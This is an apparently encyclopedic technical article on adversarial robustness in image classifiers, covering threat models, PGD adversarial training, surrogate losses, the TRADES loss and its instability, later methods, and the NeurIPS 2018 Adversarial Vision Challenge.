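# Regularisation and surrogate-loss training for robustness to unseen adversarial attacks

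## Adversarial examples, threat models and unseen attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still give it the original label. In image classifiers, the usual example, a change too faint to notice can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Most defences train the model on inputs altered in one known way, which may help much less against other kinds of alteration. Regularisation and surrogate-loss training both aim for broader protection. Regularisation adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, to favour models with some property, such as outputs that change little when the input changes little. Surrogate-loss training minimises a substitute for the quantity the developer cares about. It is still an open question for both methods whether a gain measured on one attack carries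 over to other attacks, datasets and kinds of model.

In an early account of the problem, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the small change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error. They found that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel value in a photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The classifier, GoogLeNet, had labelled the original a panda, but it labelled the altered copy a gibbon, according to the caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

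Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear model. Suppose the model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who changes each input by ε, in whichever direction helps the attack, moves the output by εmn. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, even though no input changes by more than ε.

### Threat models and robust risk

A threat model specifies which altered versions of each input an attacker is assumed to be able to produce. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) represents it as a function N that maps each input x to the set N(x) of these versions. The set always contains x itself, since the attacker may leave the input unchanged.

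The most studied threat models limit the Lp norm of the change, so that N(x) holds every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, uses an L∞ radius of 8/255 and an L2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Neither of the resulting sets contains the other. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Within the L2 radius, an attacker can change one value by 0.5, which the L∞ radius rules out, or all of them by about 0.009. The L∞ radius lets the attacker change every value by 0.031 at once, and that change has an L2 length of about 1.74, well over the L2 radius.

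Croce and colleagues call robustness to small Lp changes necessary but not sufficient, and many attacks fall outside the Lp family. StAdv (Xiao and colleagues, 2018) moves pixels by small distances so that shapes bend slightly. ReColor (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) shifts an image's colours without moving its shapes. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), also covers attacks on physical objects and attacks in a latent space, a model's compressed internal representation of images.

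Given a threat model, the robust risk of a classifier f is the expected maximum loss over N(x):

R(f, N) = E [ max ℓ(f(x′), y), over all x′ in N(x) ]

Here y is the correct label, ℓ is a loss function and the expectation is over the data. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, robust accuracy is one minus this risk. Because of the maximum, an image counts as correct only if the model is right on every altered version in the set.

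### Adversarial training and one step of PGD

Adversarial training trains the model on attacked inputs and regenerates them against the current model at every step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form as a min-max problem over the model's weights θ:

minimise over θ: E [ max L(θ, x′, y), over all x′ in N(x) ]

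The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner one exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. A single step under an L∞ limit is

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has left the allowed set to the nearest allowed value. On CIFAR-10, the attack took seven steps of size 2 from a random start, within a radius of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. For example, a pixel with an original value of 100 can range from 92 to 108. If it is now at 107, a positive gradient moves it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108, while a negative gradient moves it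 to 105. After the seventh step, the defender updates the weights using the altered image and its original label. The next attack on that image starts afresh against the new weights.

Random noise of the same size is a poor substitute for this search because random changes mostly cancel out in high dimensions, so noise rarely produces a hard training example. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on two kinds of noise and still saw error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 per cent on inputs altered by a one-step gradient attack. Training on the attacked inputs reduced the error rate to 17.9 per cent.

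Adversarial training gave partial protection but lowered accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 45.8 per cent of test images correctly under 20 steps of PGD. Its clean accuracy was 87.3 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for their wide network with ordinary training.

### How researchers measure robustness

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, weights and defence, and can therefore compute gradients. The 45.8 per cent figure comes from a white-box attack.

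A black-box attacker has no access to the model's parameters. They can query the model and observe its outputs, or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they transfer. When Mądry and colleagues made seven-step PGD examples on a separately trained copy of their network, the original network's accuracy was 64.2 per cent, compared with 50.0 per cent when the examples were made on the original itself. *Adversarial example generation, defense, and application* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still divides attacks into white-box and black-box.

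An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. For instance, some defences clean the image with a filter that has no usable derivative. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, often broke such defences by applying the filter as normal in the forward pass and computing gradients as if it left the image unchanged.

AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of attacks that needs no hand tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it from two versions of PGD that set their own step size, FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, and the black-box Square Attack. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, with a drop of more than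 ten percentage points for 13 models. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defences. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so any robust accuracy measured by attacking a model is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

Gradient masking is a failure in which gradients become useless to the attacker while adversarial examples still exist. For example, multiplying a network's logits (its class scores before they become probabilities) by a large constant does not change its predictions, but it can make the probability of the predicted class round to exactly 1 and the computed gradient round to 0, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference, found that seven relied on such effects, and broke six of those completely and one partially. Their warning signs include a black-box attack that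 outperforms a white-box one, and an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change. Penalties that shrink gradients especially need these checks, because a smaller gradient does not by itself mean that the nearest adversarial example is further away.

### Surrogate losses and regularisers

Developers want to minimise the error rate, but gradient methods cannot do this directly. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every answer unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and when an answer does change, the error rate jumps. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that stands in for the error rate. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. When a model errs, it gives the correct class a probability of at most half, so with base-2 logarithms the loss is at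 least 1. This makes average cross-entropy an upper bound on the error rate, so lowering it helps the defender by limiting how high the error rate can be.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that maximising cross-entropy may not help the attacker. In a numerical version of their example with ten classes, suppose one altered image gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. A different alteration gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. Only the second alteration causes an error, but its cross-entropy is about 1.03 bits, compared with 3.18 for the first. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose the first, which is harmless. Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker instead maximise the margin, which is the highest wrong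 logit minus the correct one and is positive exactly when the model errs. The defender can still minimise cross-entropy.

The choice of attack loss also matters outside this constructed case. Croce and Hein ran one of their PGD variants on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. Average robust accuracy was 54.00 per cent when the attack maximised cross-entropy and 49.46 per cent when it maximised a margin.

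A regulariser, unlike a surrogate loss, is a penalty Ω that the developer adds to the loss with a weight λ, so that training minimises loss + λΩ. The loss measures how well the model's answers fit the labels, while the penalty measures another property of the model, such as the size of its weights or how far its outputs move when the input changes. Computing the penalty often requires no labels.

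A method can be both. The simplest illustration is logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, which Goodfellow and colleagues worked through. With weights w, offset b and labels y of +1 or −1, the worst L∞ change of size ε lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training then minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

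This loss replaces the ordinary one and contains a penalty on the weights. Because the penalty is inside the logarithm, its influence fades once the model is right by a wide margin, whereas an ordinary L1 regulariser sits outside the logarithm and keeps shrinking the weights throughout training. For a deeper network on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε at 0.25, but an L1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even at a coefficient of 0.0025 and left training error above 5 per cent.

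### Two meanings of "unseen"

Researchers use "unseen attack" (or "unforeseen attack") in two senses. In the looser sense, it is any attack that the developer did not use to design or train the defence. Dai and colleagues use a stricter sense, which compares the threat model used in training (the source, S) with the one the attacker uses at test time (the target, T). The attacker is unforeseen only if T strictly contains S, which means that for almost every input the attacker can do everything the defender trained against and more.

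If a developer trains against an L2 ball of radius 0.5, an attack with an L2 ball of radius 1 is unseen in both senses, because the larger ball contains the smaller one and training never covered the rest of it. StAdv is unseen only in the looser sense. A small L2 change can make an image brighter than its brightest point, but moving pixels cannot, so StAdv does not contain the radius-0.5 ball. That ball does not contain StAdv either. If a sharp vertical black-to-white edge runs the full height of a CIFAR-10 image, shifting it sideways by a tenth of a pixel changes 96 values by about 0.1 each, an L2 distance of 0.98.

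The stricter sense allows some mathematical comparison. If T contains S, robust risk on T is at least as high as on S, and Dai and colleagues derive a bound on the gap. If T lies inside S, good results on S carry over to T. Neither StAdv nor the L2 ball contains the other, so accuracy under one could be higher or lower than under the other. A tester can make the comparison possible again by letting the attacker use either, since the union of the two sets strictly contains the L2 ball. Robust accuracy on that union is called union accuracy, the share of images that the model gets right under every attack in the set.

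The stricter sense also includes cases that some researchers would not count. *Generalized adversarial defense against unseen attacks* (2024), a survey of the field, requires unseen attacks to differ from the training attacks in principle, not just in the parameters of the same method. A larger L2 radius hardly meets that standard, and StAdv is a much better test.

Under either definition, a new attack method differs from a new threat model. The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues is meant to produce a defence that holds against every method within one threat model, because if the loss is small everywhere in N(x), it does not matter how the attacker searches the set. Their results give this some support. They trained against PGD on cross-entropy, and when they switched to a margin-based loss at test time, accuracy was 46.8 per cent, close to the 45.8 per cent under PGD.

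A defence that holds across threat models must work on inputs outside the N(x) used in training, and the min-max objective gives no guarantee for those inputs. Athalye and colleagues noted that training only on L∞ examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures. Mądry and colleagues found that their L∞-trained MNIST network kept fairly good accuracy against L2 changes, but they tested this only with PGD, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the network's L2 robustness.

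The distinction affects how to interpret a fall in robust accuracy. If AutoAttack lowers the measured robust accuracy of an L∞-trained model at the radius used in training, the earlier measurement was too high. StAdv can lower accuracy even when the L∞ measurement was correct, because robustness to L∞ perturbations may not extend to moved pixels.

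## TRADES: a surrogate loss with a robustness term

TRADES is a training loss that measures accuracy and stability separately. One term measures how well the model classifies clean images. The other measures how far an attacker can move the model's output from its output on the clean image, and the developer sets this term's weight. Standard adversarial training instead uses a single loss on attacked images, which mixes the model's ordinary mistakes with those the attacker causes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived TRADES from an upper bound on robust error, and researchers still use it as a baseline.

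### Natural error and boundary error

The derivation covers two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. The model gives each input x a score f(x) and predicts its sign, so f(x)y is positive when the prediction is correct. Natural error is one minus clean accuracy, and robust error is one minus robust accuracy against an attacker who can move each input by up to ε.

An input can count towards robust error in two ways. Either the model is already wrong on x, or it is right on x but an allowed change takes the input across the decision boundary, where the score changes sign. Zhang and colleagues call the share of inputs in the latter group the boundary error. No input belongs to both groups, so

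R_rob(f) = R_nat(f) + R_bdy(f)

The paper also gives an example in which no classifier does well on both natural error and boundary error. The input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its label alternates between −1 and +1 in stripes of width ε, which is also the distance that the attacker can move the input. If ε is 0.1, there are ten stripes. The Bayes classifier, which gives each input its most probable label, follows the stripes and makes no mistakes on clean inputs. But every input lies within 0.1 of another stripe. An input at 0.23 has the label −1, and the attacker can change the classifier's prediction to +1 by moving the input to 0.19. The Bayes classifier has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 1, so its robust error is 1. A classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong on half the inputs, but no attack can change its prediction, so its natural and robust errors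 are both 1/2.

In this example the true label changes within the attacker's reach, since +1 is the correct label at 0.19. That doesn't usually happen with photographs. The example proves that robustness and accuracy can conflict, but we need experiments to find out whether they conflict on photographs.

### From error rates to a differentiable bound

For training, Zhang and colleagues replace both error rates with a surrogate loss φ, which they require to be classification-calibrated. This means that whenever one label is more probable than the other, a score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score overall.

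The hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), where a is the score multiplied by the label, meets this condition. Suppose an input has the label +1 with probability 0.8. The best score is 1, which gives an expected loss of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the score has to be zero or negative, the best choice is 0 and the expected loss is 1. A model that gives the less probable answer therefore has an expected loss at least 0.6 above the minimum.

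A function ψ, which depends on the choice of φ, converts such gaps in loss into gaps in error. For the hinge loss ψ(θ) is simply θ, so if the average loss is within 0.05 of its minimum, natural error is within 0.05 of its minimum too. Theorem 3.1 adds a term for the attacker. For any calibrated, non-negative φ with φ(0) ≥ 1, and any λ > 0,

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + E [ max φ( f(x′)f(x)/λ ), over all x′ within ε of x ]

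R_φ(f) is the model's average surrogate loss on clean inputs, and the asterisks mark the lowest values any classifier could reach. The ψ⁻¹ term limits excess natural error. The expectation limits boundary error, because if the attacker can change the sign of the score, f(x′)f(x) is zero or negative and the usual decreasing losses give at least 1. This second term compares only the model's outputs on x′ and x, and does not use the label y.

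Zhang and colleagues also prove that no tighter bound holds in general, since for any level of excess robust error there are a data distribution and a model for which the two sides are almost equal. The bound was looser on real data. When they trained a classifier to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart, using the hinge loss and an L∞ radius of 0.1, the two sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007. They took this as confirmation that the bound is tight, but the robust error was itself only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it was meant to estimate.

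### The training loss, step by step

For more than two classes, the loss compares probability distributions. With a weight β = 1/λ, training solves

minimise over θ: E [ CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ), over all x′ in N(x) ]

CE is cross-entropy, and f(x) now stands for the model's class probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p · ln(p/q), where p is the class's probability on the clean input and q is its probability on the attacked input. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The original paper uses cross-entropy in both places, but for a given clean output cross-entropy differs from KL only by a constant, so the same x′ maximises both. The theorem does not cover this version, and Zhang and colleagues describe the step from two classes to many as a heuristic.

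On CIFAR-10 they trained as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 images and add a little Gaussian noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.001 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale.
2. Run ten steps of PGD with a step size of 0.007 and an L∞ radius of 0.031, maximising the divergence between the clean and altered outputs.
3. Compute the loss, with the clean image and its label in the cross-entropy term and both images in the divergence term, and update the weights.

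The noise is about a quarter of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, but the search cannot start without it. When x′ equals x, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. Adversarial training avoids this problem because its attacker maximises the loss against the label, which usually has a nonzero gradient at the clean image.

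Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The cross-entropy term is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226. With a weight of 6 on the divergence, the total loss is 0.105 + 6 × 0.226, or about 1.46. Adversarial training would use only the attacked image, with a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.511.

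Suppose another model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on both images. Its loss under adversarial training is still 0.511. Under TRADES the divergence is zero, so the loss falls from 1.46 to 0.511, even though this model is less confident on the clean image and no more accurate on the attacked one. A high weight can therefore push training towards low-confidence, uniform outputs, which is one way clean accuracy can fall.

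### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, with ten different weights on the robustness term and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD. The table shows four of the ten. Boundary error is the difference between the two accuracies, and all figures are percentages.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
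| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

As the weight rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by about 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by another 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by more than 5. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.1, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.09 to 95.65 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

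The best-known result comes from a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10, trained with a weight of 6. It reached 56.61 per cent robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and 84.92 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 47.04 and 87.30 per cent for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Natural error was therefore 2.4 points higher and boundary error 12 points lower. With a weight of 1, robust accuracy was 49.14 per cent and clean accuracy was 88.64 per cent, both higher than the older network's. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, TRADES barely improved on adversarial training, reaching 96.07 per cent compared with 96.01.

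AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy measured on CIFAR-10, but the TRADES network still scored higher than that of Mądry and colleagues. Croce and Hein measured 53.08 per cent for TRADES and 44.04 per cent for the Mądry network.

Some of that lead probably reflects how the older network was trained. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through and then falls, which is called robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, argued for stopping at the peak. Their network was twice as wide as the 2019 TRADES network and reached 53.42 per cent under AutoAttack, according to the comparison in Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*. A well-tuned TRADES network of that size reached 56.70 per cent, but its training also averaged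 the weights over time, so the loss may not account for the whole difference.

### One known threat model

The derivation of TRADES assumes a single threat model, known before training. The radius ε and its norm appear in the definition of boundary error, in the theorem and in the attack that generates x′. Natural error does not depend on the attacker, so a change of threat model affects only the boundary error. The theorem bounds boundary error only inside the ball used in training. Zhang and colleagues say their framework could extend to rotations and deformations, but the developer would still have to specify the allowed changes in advance.

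The TRADES experiments provide little evidence about robustness to unseen threat models. On CIFAR-10, they included several other attack methods, among them DeepFool and PGD with momentum, but kept to the L∞ radius of 0.031 used in training. On MNIST, they included one L2-limited attack, with a radius of 0.005, and accuracy under it was 99.46 per cent. That attack cannot change any pixel by more than 0.005, and the network had trained against changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, so training already covered every change the attack could make. Separate evidence comes from the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which an entry based on TRADES won. The challenge used black-box attacks scored by L2 distance.

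### When minimising the surrogate does not minimise robust error

Even within one threat model, minimising an upper bound on the error rate may not minimise the error rate itself. It does if the surrogate loss is consistent, which means that the error rate approaches its minimum as the surrogate loss approaches its own. Calibration guarantees consistency in ordinary classification but not when there is an attacker, and convex losses such as the hinge loss and cross-entropy can then be inconsistent.

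Suppose a single input has the label +1 half the time and −1 the other half. A classifier that predicts +1 everywhere in the ball around it has a robust error of 1/2, which is the best possible. Another model gives this input a score of 0.01 and a nearby point in the ball a score of −0.01. An attacker can make this model wrong for either label, so its robust error is 1. Its worst-case hinge loss is 1.01 for either label, close to the lowest average any model can reach, which is 1. As the two scores shrink towards zero, the loss approaches this minimum while the robust error stays at 1.

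Convexity causes this, because when the two labels are equally likely, the average of a convex loss is never lower at a nonzero score than at zero. Near zero, a tiny difference in score between neighbouring points is enough to change the predicted label. If the hinge loss is cut off at 1, it is no longer convex and the problem disappears. The model whose scores change sign near zero then has a loss of 1, while a model with a constant score of 1 has an average loss of 1/2.

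Awasthi and colleagues cite their 2021 result that a loss is never H-consistent if it takes the maximum of a convex function over the allowed inputs. H-consistent means consistent when the developer must choose from a particular set H of models. The result covers the cross-entropy loss in adversarial training. Researchers have disputed the exact scope of such results. Robey and colleagues note that the 2021 work challenged two other groups' earlier claims about linear models.

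TRADES has a different form, so Awasthi and colleagues constructed separate counterexamples for it. The counterexamples use linear classifiers with a weight vector w of length 1 and attacks with an L2 limit. In one of them, TRADES is not H-consistent for any value of λ, even though some classifier has zero robust error.

A small example of the same kind shows that the TRADES loss can be lower for a classifier that makes errors than for a robust one. Suppose that 90 per cent of inputs are at the point (1, 0) and 10 per cent at (−0.3, 0.9), that all of them have the label +1, and that the attacker can move an input by 0.1. With w at (0.71, 0.71), the scores are 0.71 and 0.42. An attack can lower a score by at most 0.1, so robust error is zero. With w at (1, 0), the scores are 1 and −0.3, and the model is wrong on a tenth of the inputs. But with the logistic loss and λ at 1, the TRADES loss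 is 0.93 for the robust classifier and 0.74 for the faulty one. Both terms of the loss keep falling as the scores of the large group rise, even though those inputs are already safe, and this outweighs the errors on the small group. A deep network can often raise all its scores at once, so it need not face the same conflict, and the theorems do not show how often training with TRADES produces a poor network in practice.

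The alternative that Awasthi and colleagues propose, the smooth adversarial loss, also has a clean term and a stability term. In the two-class version it is

Φ(yf(x)) + ν · max | yf(x) − yf(x′) |, over all x′ within the allowed distance that lower the correct score

where Φ is a decreasing function and ν is at least as large as its steepest slope. Because Φ cannot rise faster than ν times the drop in score, the sum is never lower than the worst-case value of Φ. In the linear case above, the attacker can lower every score by exactly 0.1, so the stability term is the same for both classifiers and Φ decides between them. If Φ is the clipped loss that falls from 1 at a score of 0 to 0 at a score of 0.4, it is zero for the robust classifier and 0.1 for the faulty one.

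Awasthi and colleagues compared this method with well-tuned TRADES on CIFAR-10, using networks of three sizes. It improved robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.4 to 0.5 points and clean accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 points. Robust accuracy rose by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.24 points on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the gain was close to the variation between runs. The experiments used convex versions of Φ, which are easier to optimise. For these versions they prove an upper bound on excess robust error, but the bound need not shrink to zero as training succeeds. All the tests used the L∞ radius from training, so they show a slightly better balance between accuracy and robustness within one threat model but don't measure robustness to unseen attacks.

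### What the attacker should maximise

Robey and colleagues object that the attacker in adversarial training should maximise the margin, not the surrogate loss. The same objection applies to TRADES, where the attacker maximises the divergence from the clean output. Suppose the clean probabilities for three classes are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), with the correct class first. One altered image gives (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), and another gives (0.45, 0.50, 0.05). Only the second is misclassified, but its divergence is 0.27, compared with 0.53 for the first. The attacker therefore chooses the first, and TRADES trains on an image that the model already classifies correctly.

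Robey and colleagues based their training method, BETA-AT, on the margin. For each wrong class, it searches for the input change that most raises that class's logit above the correct one, then trains on the most damaging of these changes. They compared it with TRADES at a weight of 5 and with ordinary adversarial training, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. BETA-AT had little robust overfitting. With a ten-step search, its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 45.67 per cent at the best checkpoint and 45.39 at the end of training, while TRADES's accuracy fell from 47.85 to 42.31.

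The same experiment shows that the ranking can depend on the attack, even within one threat model. At the best checkpoints, TRADES scored 47.76 per cent under 40-step PGD, against 45.91 for adversarial training. Under APGD, the PGD variant used in AutoAttack, TRADES scored 43.34 and adversarial training 44.36. If each method is judged by its lowest score across the attacks, the two are almost level, at 43.34 per cent for TRADES and 43.64 for adversarial training. These results come from single attacks on a small network, and they do not overturn the larger lead that Croce and Hein measured.

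### When TRADES overestimates its own robustness

A more serious failure occurs when training produces gradient masking. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 several times with identical settings and different random seeds. In a normal run, accuracy was 24.41 per cent under ten-step PGD and 20.27 per cent under AutoAttack. In an unstable run, PGD accuracy was higher, at 28.72 per cent, but AutoAttack accuracy was only 10.42 per cent, so a developer who chose between the two networks by PGD accuracy would have picked the less robust one. The black-box Square Attack alone reduced the unstable network's accuracy to 12.15 per cent.

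They counted a run as unstable if PGD accuracy was at least eight points above accuracy under Square Attack. The table shows how many of ten runs were unstable on CIFAR-100 with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Weight β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Low weights, small batches and high learning rates all raised the risk of instability. At a weight of 3 and a batch size of 128, all ten runs were unstable with a learning rate of 0.05, but none were unstable with 0.01. The risk also seems to rise with the number of classes. At a weight of 1 and a batch size of 256, one run in six was unstable on CIFAR-10, compared with two in three on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Lowering the learning rate during training did not help at a weight of 1, where three runs on CIFAR-100 averaged 28.80 per cent accuracy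 under PGD but 4.82 per cent under AutoAttack.

The 2019 headline result used CIFAR-10 with a weight of 6, which is on the safer side of this pattern, and the AutoAttack figure of 53.08 per cent shows no sign of such a collapse. The weight of 1, which Zhang and colleagues also recommended, is much riskier on datasets with many classes.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the divergence term. The attack raises the divergence and the weight update lowers it, and neither step uses the label. Training can reduce this term by making the model stable, or by making the loss surface so jagged that the training attack misses large divergences. In one unstable run, the gradient of the divergence term spiked as the instability began, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. For some epochs the model was more accurate on the attacked training images than on the clean ones,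 which should not happen if the attack is working.

Their remedy uses the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attacker kept following the gradient from the point where the attack stopped. A value near zero means the attack had converged, and a high value suggests masking. After each epoch, the developer computes FOSC on the validation images. If it is above a threshold, the developer rejects that checkpoint and adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. The noise causes large errors and therefore large weight updates, which can move the model out of the jagged region. Li and colleagues got the idea from runs that had recovered on their own after a similar disturbance.

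On seeds that had produced unstable runs, the remedy raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.92 to 19.99 per cent, about the level of normal runs. PGD accuracy fell from 27.63 to 24.50 per cent because the earlier figure was inflated. The method repairs failed runs but adds no robustness beyond what TRADES normally gives. It also does not replace testing against a black-box attack, because the developer has to choose the threshold.

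### Successors, extra data and TRADES as a baseline

Several later methods keep the structure of TRADES but change how it treats particular images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) introduced MART, which multiplies the divergence by one minus the clean probability of the correct class. In the worked case above, that factor is 0.1, so the weighted divergence falls from 1.36 to 0.136. For an image whose correct class has a clean probability of 0.2, the factor is 0.8. The stability penalty therefore falls mainly on images the model gets wrong or barely gets right. MART also computes its classification term on the attacked image and adds a penalty on the most probable wrong class. In the comparison by Robey and colleagues, MART's accuracy under APGD was 45.00 per cent, compared with 43.34 per cent for TRADES, but its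 clean accuracy was nearly three points lower.

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) aims to recover clean accuracy. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, argued that adversarial training moves the decision boundary further than necessary along the directions that attackers use. HAT keeps both TRADES terms and adds a third, which doubles the change that the attacker found and trains the model to give the resulting image the label that an ordinarily trained network gives to the attacked image. If the ordinary network labels an attacked image of a dog "cat", the new model is trained to label that image "dog" and the image with the doubled change "cat", which keeps the boundary between the two. Both TRADES and HAT still generate their training attacks within one chosen threat model.

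Extra data has made a larger difference than these changes to the loss. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that developers can compute the divergence term on unlabelled images. Later work labelled the extra images with another model's predictions so that both terms could use them. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used the TRADES loss with a large set of generated images. Their WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.31 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, according to Robey and colleagues. Awasthi and colleagues' well-tuned TRADES network of the same size, trained without extra data, reached 55.19 per cent.

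TRADES is also a baseline in recent work on reducing the compute needed for training. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that generate each training attack in a single step. It used TRADES and ten-step adversarial training as upper-bound baselines, meaning compute-heavy methods whose robustness is a target for faster ones. Li and colleagues had found unstable TRADES runs on two of its datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and argue that researchers should not fully trust TRADES as a baseline without their remedy. *SORA* reports AutoAttack accuracy for all its baselines, which would reveal such a run. A comparison based on ten-step PGD alone could overstate TRADES's robustness and make a sound new method look worse than it is.

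## The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

Developers who test their own defence choose the attacks, and they may leave out one that would break it. In the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, other teams built the attacks and had a reason to make them strong. A team using TRADES won the defence track. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues set out the plan for the contest in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) and reported the outcome in a book chapter with the same title (2020).

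The contest had three tracks. Defenders submitted image classifiers, untargeted attackers tried to make a classifier give any wrong label, and targeted attackers tried to make it give one particular wrong label.

### Attacks that see only the label

The classifiers sorted colour photographs of 64 by 64 pixels into the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The organisers thought that full ImageNet would take too much computing time, and that CIFAR-10 images were so small that even people often struggled to recognise them. They collected new test images and kept them secret until the end of the challenge.

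For each photograph, an attack could query the model up to 1,000 times and received only the predicted label each time. Brendel and colleagues chose this black-box setting partly because deployed systems often reveal no gradients or confidence scores. A defence can also easily mask gradients and scores, but every classifier has to output a label. The rules required models to be deterministic and to keep no memory of earlier images, so a defence could not add fresh random noise or recognise a repeated query.

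The winning untargeted attack, by Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, needed only labels from the real model. It computed two promising directions of change on each of eleven substitute models. It moved the photograph along each direction in growing steps until the real model's label changed, then used a binary search to find where the change occurred. For example, if the label is right at a distance of 1 and wrong at 2, a query at 1.5 shows which half contains the boundary. The attack kept the closest adversarial example and refined it with the Boundary Attack, which takes random steps along the decision boundary to get closer to the original photograph.

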